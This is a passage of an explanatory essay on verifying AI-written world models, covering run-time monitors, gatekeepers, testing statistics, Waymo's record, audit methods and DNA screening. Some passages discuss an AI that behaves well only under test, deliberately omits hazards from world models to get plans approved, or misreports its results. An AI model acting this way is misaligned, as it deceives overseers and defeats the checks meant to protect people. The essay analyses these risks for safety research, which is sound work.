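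Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their research survey *Towards Safe World Models*, add that a simulated test is stronger evidence if the simulator is independent of the system under test. If one AI wrote both a vehicle's world model and the simulator, it might leave ice out of both, and the vehicle could pass its simulated winter tests without ever encountering ice. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that an error in a reused simulator can spread to every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it. It proposes basing the validation standard on what the simulator is used for, regardless of its type. A system that learned in simulation would need real-world tests before release, including tests in conditions where the simulation stops being reliable.

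### How much failure-free trials can prove

Real trials have a limit that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

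n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

A hundred safe winter stops therefore show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of such stops fail. A thousand safe stops lower the limit to 0.3%. Unlike the theorem about plausible theories, this result holds even if no one has listed the true theory, or any theory. It requires independent trials, conditions like those in which people will use the system, and a system that stays the same, so strictly speaking, n goes back to zero after a software update.

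Very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for a single system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one such computer would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 computers, they would still wait 114 years.

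Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program receives only one input a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to reach the same point. But most control systems receive many inputs a second. Testing a vehicle faster than real time also requires simulating the road, so the result depends on the simulator.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to test the safety of automated cars. The American death rate in traffic was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would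 take 8.8 billion miles.

Common harms are much easier to test for. Drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches them. Road tests can therefore show whether a car often injures people long before they can show whether it rarely kills them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the main industrial standard for safety-related electronics states that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels.

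The same arithmetic limits how quickly developers should move from one stage to the next. Suppose an engineer initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A thousand safe trips are therefore fairly weak evidence that the next thousand will be safe, and they give no reason to expect a million more.

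### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system's reliability before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed, lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could defend. The conservative version requires much less, such as the probability θ that the system will never fail in the way under study. It then distributes the remaining probability across the possible failure rates in whatever way gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

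Suppose the engineer wants to claim that the failure rate is at most b. In the worst case, the rest of the probability sits just above b, because a system with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the trials. By Bayes' rule, after n trials without a failure, the probability that the claim is false is at most

(1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The table shows how much testing is needed to reduce this to 5%.

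| Prior probability that the system never fails | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed if b is one failure per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1/b | about 590,000 years |
| 0.5 | 2.9/b | about 340,000 years |
| 0.9 | 0.75/b | about 85,000 years |

An engineer who thinks the odds are even needs almost as much testing as the 3/n rule requires, and a sceptic needs more. Strong prior confidence cuts the requirement by three quarters, to 85,000 years, which is still far too long. For a more modest target, such as one failure in 10,000 trips, it would cut the requirement from 30,000 trips to 7,500, which could matter a lot.

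The method can also combine a proof with road tests. The braking rule's proof shows that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle if the model is adequate and the installed software matches the description. The proof establishes neither condition, so θ is roughly the engineer's probability that both hold. By the formula, anyone who sets θ at 0.95 needs no road tests for 95% confidence, so the choice of 0.95 needs justification. When Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to automated cars in 2020, they found that strong grounds for confidence can greatly reduce the driving needed. They also warned that some seemingly conservative shortcuts produce over-optimistic results.

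### Turning a proof's premises into alarms

After testing ends, a run-time monitor continues to compare observations with the model's predictions and triggers a fallback when they disagree. A hand-written monitor may check the wrong thing. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this by deriving the monitor from the same model that the safety proof uses. The resulting formula is true of consecutive sensor readings only if the model allows the change from one to the next.

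For the braking model, suppose the vehicle brakes fully for τ seconds and its speed falls from v₀ to v₁. Since M allows rates from 4 to 8 m/s², the formula is

4τ ≤ v₀ − v₁ ≤ 8τ.

In a tenth of a second, the vehicle should slow by 0.4 to 0.8 m/s. On ice where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it slows by only 0.2 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm.

As long as the formula has been true at every check, M allows the vehicle's history, so the safety theorem has applied to it up to now. The engineer can know that the proof covered the last hour of driving without having to trust a statement about every road. That is a large improvement, but it concerns only the past. In this example, the vehicle has 60 metres of clear road when it decides to brake. It covers 10 metres while reacting and another 2 before the first check fails. It then has 48 metres left and needs 98 to stop, so it crashes even though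 the alarm is correct.

ModelPlex can also derive checks that test each control decision before it takes effect and test whether the system would stay safe until the next reading despite disturbances up to a stated size. This deals with the delay, as long as the actual disturbances don't exceed that size.

The black-box simplex design is meant to act earlier. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, with a simpler one ready to take over. Before each step, a checker works out whether the simpler controller could still bring the system to safety after that step. If it couldn't, the simpler controller takes over immediately. The gatekeeper in the braking example followed this rule when it allowed the AI to hold its speed with 85 metres clear but not with 75. Ammann likes the design because the proof has to cover only a step or two and a recovery, however complicated the advanced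 controller's plans are.

But the checker needs a model to work out whether recovery is possible. It will approve too short a gap on ice if it uses M, and hold up traffic on dry roads if it uses the cautious model.

A monitor can reduce this trade-off if it detects ice before the vehicle needs to stop, for example from slight wheel slip in ordinary driving. On ice where the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², it can stop within 60 metres from speeds up to about 14.5 m/s. Slowing to that speed from 20 m/s takes about 2.7 seconds. The vehicle may hit an obstacle that appears during that time, but without the monitor this risk would last for the whole length of the ice.

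Ammann suggests a similar arrangement for the table-tennis robot. A monitor could detect that the ball was no longer bouncing as the simulator predicted and switch to a backup controller.

### Would a real guarantee need a monitor?

A guarantee proved from a model holds only if the model matches the real system, so monitoring is still useful alongside a real guarantee, contrary to Hatfield-Dodds's remark that it would be pointless. A monitor checks whether that condition holds as the system runs, and ModelPlex derives its monitor from the proof itself.

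The objection is a reason not to call the combination a guarantee without further explanation. A safety case that relies on a monitor must also establish three more claims about the world: that the sensors will reveal the mismatch, that the alarm will come early enough, and that the backup will work in conditions that the main model got wrong.

Multiplying the failure rates of a model and its monitor gives the risk of an undetected error only if the monitor is no more likely to fail on the trips where the model is wrong. In that case, if the model is wrong on one trip in a thousand and the monitor misses one error in a thousand, the risk is one in a million per trip. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for backup programs written by separate teams. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about once in ten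 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and the testers will wrongly conclude that the programs are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

A monitor and a world model have even more in common than those programs did. They usually depend on the same sensors, and ModelPlex derives the monitor from the model. Separate sensors and a backup with a simpler model would help, but testers couldn't measure the benefit precisely if joint failures were rare.

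### Harms that arrive without an alarm

The crash on ice shows that an alarm is useless if the harm happens before anyone can respond. The same would be true of a laboratory system that released a dangerous virus. Staged testing has this problem too, because the trial that reveals the hazard may also cause the disaster. Smaller trials help if the damage grows with the size of the trial, as it does for delivery vehicles, but not if the harm from a single error can spread.

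A monitor can also miss effects that build up slowly. Suppose heavy delivery vehicles gradually weaken an old bridge, and the model treats the bridge's strength as constant. Every crossing goes as the model predicts until a girder breaks. A monitor that compares readings from one second to the next won't detect the weakening, and a month's trial will end before the girder breaks. Engineers could add a strain gauge and an annual inspection, but only if someone suspects the bridge is weakening.

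A monitor also can't respond to what its sensors don't measure. A speed estimate based on wheel rotation, for example, can be wrong when the wheels slip. If the wheels slow at 5 m/s² while the vehicle slows at only 2 m/s², the readings stay within the range that M allows, so the monitor reports no problem even though the model is wrong and the vehicle is about to crash.

Finally, a system may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with ordinary software, which recognised the standard emissions test and fully controlled the exhaust only while the test lasted. The 3/n bound fails here however large n is, because the trials no longer represent normal use. A capable AI might recognise a test from subtler clues, or behave well through every stage of limited control until it had more power. The gatekeeper has an advantage over testing alone because it requires a proof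 for each action whatever the AI intends, so good behaviour during the trial is not the only evidence. But the proof still relies on the world model, and a deceptive AI could look for actions whose harm the model leaves out and save them for later.

### Storms and roadworks

Hurricane forecasting comes close to ideal conditions for testing a model. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and added Google DeepMind's model to some of its blended forecasts in 2026. On average, the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Lowry reports that by September it had predicted storm tracks across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than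 any other public model or the Center's own forecasts.

Forecasters can trust that record because they can check each forecast within days, and a busy season brings many storms. The forecast also doesn't affect the storm, so no planner is steering events towards the model's mistakes. And people compare several models before they issue a warning. The Center's Dan Brown says that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists decide which to believe, using live data from aircraft and satellites. A gatekeeper that relied on one model couldn't make this comparison.

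Even this record mainly shows averages. A small average error is very useful for planning evacuations along a coast, but it doesn't prove that a storm can't reach a particular town.

Automated cars are harder to judge because their own choices affect what happens. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These results are strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, but Waymo had to put the cars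 on the road to collect that evidence.

The average covers large differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Institute found Waymo's crash rate to be 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Anyone who had tested the cars only in Phoenix would have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

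Waymo also moved onto freeways gradually. It tested there for years before offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and by November 2026 it allowed them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Yet on 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. Similar incidents in May had led to a pause and corrective changes, and Waymo had gradually reopened freeway rides from late July. After the November incidents, one of which involved police cars holding back traffic, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything.

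The crash figures are compatible with the failures at freeway closures. If one mile in 100,000 runs past a closure, 270 million miles include only 2,700 such miles. Even if each counted as an independent trial and none had gone wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate there would be about one in 900. The cars' excellent record elsewhere would hardly change that limit. The changes after May also restarted the count for closures. Bryan Reimer of MIT raises the same problem about the whole record, because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing and many of the miles belong to earlier versions.

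The staged approach worked in one respect. Regulators withdrew permission for freeways before anyone was hurt, and the taxis continued to run on ordinary streets, where the evidence for their safety is much stronger. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and more miles on empty freeways would provide little evidence of that.

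## Can people audit a world model that an AI wrote?

Road tests are a slow and sometimes dangerous way to discover that a world model leaves something out. An expert who read the model first might notice the gap without putting anyone at risk. This review matters more when an AI wrote the model, because people may have no good reason to trust the author.

An AI gains nothing by skipping a step in a proof, because the checker rejects the proof. But if it leaves a hazard out of a world model, the gatekeeper approves more of its plans. For example, a braking model without ice allows fewer outcomes than one with ice, so it is easier to prove that 60 metres is enough to stop.

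An AI could learn to leave out hazards without intending any harm if its training rewarded it for models in which proofs succeed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write new world models while an agent is already at work. A verifier checks each one against the specification and returns a counterexample if the check fails, and the language model then revises what it wrote. Successful checks could also serve as rewards in the language model's training. Suppose the counterexample is a collision between a warehouse robot and a forklift. The language model could propose a route that avoids the forklift, or it could write a model without forklifts, and the verifier would accept either. Delgrange's design offers some protection through observation rather than proof, because the agent keeps collecting observations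 and the verifier is supposed to mark rarely visited routes as uncertified.

An AI that wanted approval for a dangerous plan could leave out the same forklift on purpose, and a reader couldn't tell from the text whether the omission was careless or deliberate. Honest mistakes may turn up anywhere in a model, but a deliberate omission would probably be where reviewers are least likely to notice it. People who judge an audit by how many honest mistakes it catches could therefore greatly overestimate how many deliberate omissions it would catch.

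### The six levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic causal models, which describe what causes what and with what probability, so they can predict the effects of an action.

| Level | World model | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design | That conditions in use will resemble those in training and testing |
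| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | That a network nobody can read is right about situations nobody has tested |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models | That it does equally well on hazards outside those tests |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | The experts' knowledge and attention |
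| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws, and the measurements that describe the starting state |
| 5 | None; the specification covers every possible world | The proof checker, and the match between the device and its description |

A high level of rigour isn't always possible. A proof that a controller orders full braking whenever its sensor reads less than 60 metres can hold in every possible world, but a proof that the vehicle stops in time can't, because in some possible worlds the road is made of ice. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with more rigorous models of the engineering than of the people around it.

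"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The same program could therefore move from Level 2 to Level 3 without any change to its text, because the higher level depends on who has audited it and what they know. For most models of roads, hospitals or warehouses, Level 3 is probably the best anyone can hope for soon, so it matters a lot how much an expert audit can find.

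### What experts can miss

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose an AI writes a world model of a million lines, and an expert can read and understand 200 lines an hour. One expert would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Fifty experts could split the work and finish in a few weeks, but they might miss hazards that appear only when two parts of the model combine. A tyre specialist might approve the friction figures for ice, and a surveyor might approve the gradients, without either noticing that the program never reduces braking on an icy hill.

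The relevant knowledge may also be unwritten. A longtime local driver may know that one bridge freezes before the rest of the road, but the driver probably isn't on the audit team and may not think to mention it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI systems reviewed Python functions, each with a planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the required specialist knowledge was. One function interpolated a rate by the wrong method, but in all five reviews the AI questioned an assumption about sorting instead and declared the function correct. The experiments were contrived and used only five functions each, but a human reviewer from outside the field would probably have had the same difficulty.

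Short formal texts contain errors too. *AuXSpec* (2026) includes a human review of 300 reference problems in program specification. Each problem combines a plain-language description of a task with a program and formal conditions that the program should meet. The researchers confirmed errors in 22 problems, or 7.3%. The rate was 9.7% for easy problems and 5.5% for hard ones, perhaps because reviewers spot mistakes more readily in simple material. The researchers also searched for errors by trying to prove theorems about the problems. Of 14 problems with mistakes in the specification, only three turned up in both searches. Because the two searches found mostly different errors, there are probably others that neither found.

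A world model is likely to have many such parts. If each of a hundred parts had an independent 7.3% chance of containing an error, the chance that all were correct would be about one in 2,000.

### Missing hazards

AI reviewers are much worse at detecting missing material, such as a hazard left out of a world model, than errors on the page, such as a wrong number. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that some might be unreported. Litvak had to use deletions to make the test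 hard, because the first set of errors was too easy for the AI models.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) directly compares how well language models find wrong answers and missing ones. Researchers either added two wrong answers to an answer key or deleted two right ones, then asked the models to review it. The models caught between 71% and 86% of the wrong answers but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The largest model narrowed the gap only by proposing many unjustified additions. The gap changed in size but remained when the researchers used a stronger reviewer and showed it all the candidate answers.

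Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same pattern in medicine. They made a flawed copy of each of a set of clinical notes and measured how reliably an AI judge with the consultation transcript scored the flawed copy lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote didn't make the detection of omissions good enough to use.

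Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a language model nothing to check. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Still, one version of this method flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

Experts could audit a world model in the same way, by listing the hazards they know of and then checking whether the model includes each one. They should probably write the list before they open the model, since reading it first could narrow what they think of. The test for Level 2 already works this way, using models from the scientific literature as the list. Fox and colleagues could take their list from a transcript of the whole consultation, but no comparable record exists of everything that can happen on a road. Accident reports, repair logs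 and interviews with drivers can fill part of that gap, though they can't supply a hazard that has never occurred and that nobody has imagined.

People may be better than AI systems at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians who reviewed notes caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. This is a good reason to keep people in the audit, though the comparison favours them because physicians learn in training what a note should contain and can check for it. Someone auditing the first formal model of a particular warehouse has much less prior knowledge of what it should include.

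### Tools for auditors

ARIA's programme treats auditing AI-written world models as a central problem. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions. ARIA therefore wants tools that help people and AI systems write models together, and that draw out what the people affected know, including tacit knowledge spread across several groups. Other tools would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct their attention to the choices that most need it. ARIA aims to let a small team audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. These are goals for a programme that runs until the end of 2027, and some of the methods look more promising for finding omissions than others.

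Readable languages help an expert who already has an objection. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring models that a machine can translate into ordinary language and back with little change. This check would expose a garbled translation, but a model that left out ice would still pass, because the translation would leave it out too. There is also some tension within ARIA's plans, because the programme intends to store models as structured objects designed mainly for AI agents. People would see the models through other software, and if that software hid or misdescribed part of a model, auditors would approve something they hadn't seen.

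**Counterexamples and surprising predictions** are more useful, because they turn an omission into a statement an expert can reject. Ammann suggests that AI assistants could choose the consequences of a model that are most likely to surprise a person. A tyre engineer might not question "between 4 and 8 m/s²" but would probably object to a prediction that the vehicle will stop within 60 metres on a bridge at −10°C. However, the braking model has no variable for temperature, so a program that explored the model by varying its inputs would never produce that example. The example has to come from outside the model, and it shouldn't come from the AI that wrote the model, which might choose only examples that make the model look good.

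Experts can compare rival models to find where to look. If one model predicts a stopping distance of 60 metres and another predicts 210, the experts can ask what the second includes that the first doesn't. Litvak's results support using different AI systems to write the rivals. Adding other systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, whereas running the same general model three times found nothing new. But agreement between rivals is weaker evidence, because AI systems can miss the same things.

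Version history helps if a hazard was once in the model and later disappeared. ARIA's planned database would keep every branch and abandoned attempt, and record where each choice came from. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* suggests that the layout of such a history might matter. It describes an experiment in which AI agents received reorganised software with one check removed, along with the log of the work. The agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where the code had only moved and the log placed old and new versions side by side. After a full rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions. After another rewrite, which kept each old check as a single matching rule, they restored it in all 11 sessions. The experiment didn't isolate the cause, but it would be sensible to write each hazard in a world model as a separate, labelled rule, so that its removal is easy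 to see.

An ordinary comparison program is a better tool than a language model for finding the removed text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original document and an edited copy and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, even though simple rules are enough to solve the task. Once the program has listed the deletions, people can concentrate on whether each one was justified. They might start with edits that turned a failed proof into a successful one, since an author who left something out would benefit from those. Comparing versions can't reveal a hazard that no version contained.

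### Using AI to review AI

Nobody can read a million lines carefully every time a model changes, so AI systems will have to do much of the reviewing. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested whether language models could find errors in specifications that a language model had written. The models flagged most of the problematic specifications for people to examine, but weren't reliable enough to make the final decision.

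Letting the reviewer make repairs also risks introducing new errors. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) describes a system that tests a written specification with questions about the program it describes, then edits the specification. A human expert checked samples of the system's work against the program's source code and found that the AI judge's verdicts were right in 93 of 120 cases for the initial specification and 109 of 120 for the final one. But 5 of the 30 edits the expert examined had introduced false claims. If an AI correcting a world model introduced false claims at that rate, about 17 of every hundred corrections would do so.

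Screening also takes experts' time. In Litvak's test, one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the planted errors. The papers also had flaws that weren't planted, so some of the other comments may have been correct, but Litvak didn't measure how many were. An expert would have to check about 70 comments per paper to find out.

Research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, suggests that people still need to check the work of AI systems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. An AI reviewing its own world model might also settle for the first version that passed its tests, or reject an expert's correction to it.

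In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A modeller who made the same kind of mistake could write an equipment fault into a world model as a fact about the world, and every later proof would rely on it. These were tasks at a research organisation, and AI systems improve quickly, so the exact scores may not last. The systems also did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement, and deciding what a world model may safely omit is mostly a matter of judgement.

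An AI reviewer can help find problems in a world model even if nobody trusts it. If it reports that the braking model leaves out ice, a person can look at the model and confirm this, whatever the reviewer's motives. A false report only wastes time, so it makes sense to collect objections from reviewers that are as varied as possible. But there is no similar way to confirm a report that nothing is missing, so such a report shouldn't count for much as evidence that the model is complete.

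### How much of the modelling to leave to people

Ammann argues against fully automating world modelling, because that would expose the models to the AI's mistakes and any hidden aims it had. Ammann would instead train narrow AI systems to be highly proficient in a modelling language and to help human experts, who would write the models and ideally be able to audit all of them. Delgrange's agents, by contrast, would rewrite their own models whenever they encountered something new, often too quickly for anyone to read the result.

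Ammann's approach is the safer of the two for anything that could kill people, because an expert who decides what belongs in the model brings knowledge from outside it. It is also slower, which could gradually undermine it. If an assistant suggests 500 rules and a tired expert accepts all of them, the modelling is almost fully automated even though a person is nominally responsible for it. The 2026 thesis leaves open how much of the work AI can do, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems turn out to be.

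An organisation could check whether its experts are still contributing by secretly removing known hazards from some drafts and counting how many the experts put back. None of the studies above tried this with a world model. Twenty removals would be a small test. Even if the experts restored all 20, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate would be about 14%. Litvak also warns that planted errors may differ from natural ones. Here they would differ in one respect, because somebody has to know about a hazard before removing it.

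## For which dangers could an adequate world model be built?

An expert can add a missing hazard to a world model only if somebody knows the hazard exists. Warehouse workers know most of the hazards in their warehouse, but perhaps nobody knows the hazards of a virus that doesn't exist yet or of a message that a million people will read. The prospects for guaranteed safe AI therefore depend on which danger it is meant to prevent.

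### Proofs for drones and DNA machines

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made bolder claims in *Provably safe systems* than Dalrymple and colleagues did in their later framework. They wrote that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as human experts at any task. One of their examples is a terrorist group that designs a virus with AI, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the design software would release only molecules it could prove safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones wouldn't operate without safety proofs.

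In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that a judge would be persuaded.

Their argument that this is the only path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI may find that way. This is reasonable for a computer whose every state the axioms describe. For a DNA synthesiser, the axioms would also have to describe the people the DNA might harm. A missing proof would then show only that some situation allowed by the axioms ends in harm, and that situation might never occur in reality. Even with a proof, the DNA could still harm people in a way the axioms left out.

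### Bodies, brains and deadlines

Ammann considers Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety one of the two most substantive, along with the talk by Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson supports verification for software, but argues that the gravest AI threats all involve human bodies or minds, which are too complex to model precisely.

Dickson's main example is a machine that must refuse to make harmful DNA. Dickson says that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were that simple, simulating one body for a year would take nearly a billion billion such simulations, without counting how the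 cells affect one another.

The simulation would also need data about its starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. The data filled 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct errors by hand. At that rate, the data for just one person's whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon transform modelling. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and Dickson doubted that AGI would change much by adding more workers of the same ability. In this view, major help would come only with superintelligence, after the threats had arrived.

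This argument about timing is weaker than the other two. A thousand times as many experts could achieve a great deal, even if none were cleverer than today's experts, but they couldn't speed up an experiment that has to follow patients for five years.

Dickson treats the two proposals as nearly the same, understandably, since Tegmark and Omohundro also helped to write the later one. The objections to precise models of society and to drones with safety proofs apply mainly to the 2023 paper. So does the objection about waiting for AGI, since Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need AGI-level intelligence to turn all its knowledge into readable code. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less. For DNA synthesis, they want a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit, and their models can leave many details unspecified.

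Some of Dickson's criticisms do apply to Dalrymple and colleagues, who mention the problem of missing initial data only in a footnote that offers no solution. Their limit on the risk from DNA would also need a model of how DNA causes harm, even if that model were much less detailed than a simulation of the body.

### Limits without simulation

In the online debate over Dickson's essay, one participant objected that nobody can usefully calculate what a complex system will do far into the future, even if physics makes everything calculable in principle. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. The example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k, the total energy is

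E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Without friction, E never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, so the weight can never be more than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of 2 joules, that is 20 centimetres. The limit holds forever, and we don't need to know where the weight started, only that its energy is at most 2 joules.

With friction, the energy can only fall, so the limit still holds. Engineers call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function. Such a function can be very hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes using AI to search for similar certificates for systems too complicated to analyse by hand, such as a neural network that controls a power grid.

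A guarantee about a complex system therefore doesn't always need a detailed simulation and complete data, contrary to what Dickson suggests. But somebody has to find a suitable quantity, and the proof covers only the forces in the model. If a passer-by pushes the weight, it can move further than 20 centimetres. The participant who had raised the objection doubted that any such shortcut exists for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, and suggested limiting what they can do rather than trying to predict it.

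### A shortcut for DNA synthesis

Ammann argues that showing a virus can't enter human cells is enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. This avoids having to predict details such as how often an infected person will cough, which would take an impossible amount of data and computation. The check would model how each protein that the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of cell membrane. The virus would pass if none of its proteins could help it enter.

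If a virus codes for 20 proteins and human cells display 3,000 kinds, the check would cover 60,000 pairs, a far smaller task than simulating 36 trillion cells for years. Ammann accepts that the check would also block some useful gene therapies, presumably because many of them use modified viruses to carry genes into cells.

This is a sensible use of a cautious model, but it makes several assumptions about biology:

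- The list of surface proteins is complete, including the variants that only some people have.
- Software can tell which proteins might interact, or at least errs on the side of caution.
- Checking proteins in pairs is enough. HIV usually attaches to one protein on a cell and then to a second before it enters, so the check would have to flag proteins that perform only one step of the process.
- The virus won't acquire the ability to enter human cells through later mutations.

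A proof checker can't confirm any of these assumptions. The second is especially demanding because researchers still have to test in a laboratory whether a designed protein binds to its target. If the software wrongly cleared one dangerous protein in a thousand, that might be good enough against careless customers. But someone who could submit 10,000 dangerous designs would get about ten cleared, so the operators would need to restrict access to the check and watch for repeated attempts.

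The check would also miss harms that don't depend on a virus entering a human cell, such as those from toxins, most bacteria, and viruses that attack crops or livestock. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted into human cells with a gene-editing tool, which needs no viral protein. Each of these would need a separate model.

Ammann presents the check as the start of a larger system. Researchers would look for an antibody against each protein that might help a virus enter cells, and synthesisers wouldn't make any protein for which researchers couldn't find one. Hospitals could produce the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would look for the proteins in the environment. Ammann says this system is too hard to build with current technology and offers it as an illustration rather than a finished plan. Its advantage is that the antibodies and monitoring might still help if a dangerous virus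 got past the first check.

A defender of the proposals pointed out that they also include a narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof needs a description of the machine but no model of the human body, like the proof that a controller orders full braking whenever its sensor reads less than 60 metres. Such a synthesiser would be well worth having, but its safety would depend on the list, and a list of known pathogens may not include a newly designed one.

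### Does a dangerous plan imply a good model?

Dalrymple and colleagues also gave a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world are possible. If such models are impossible, the plans will often fail, and the danger is smaller.

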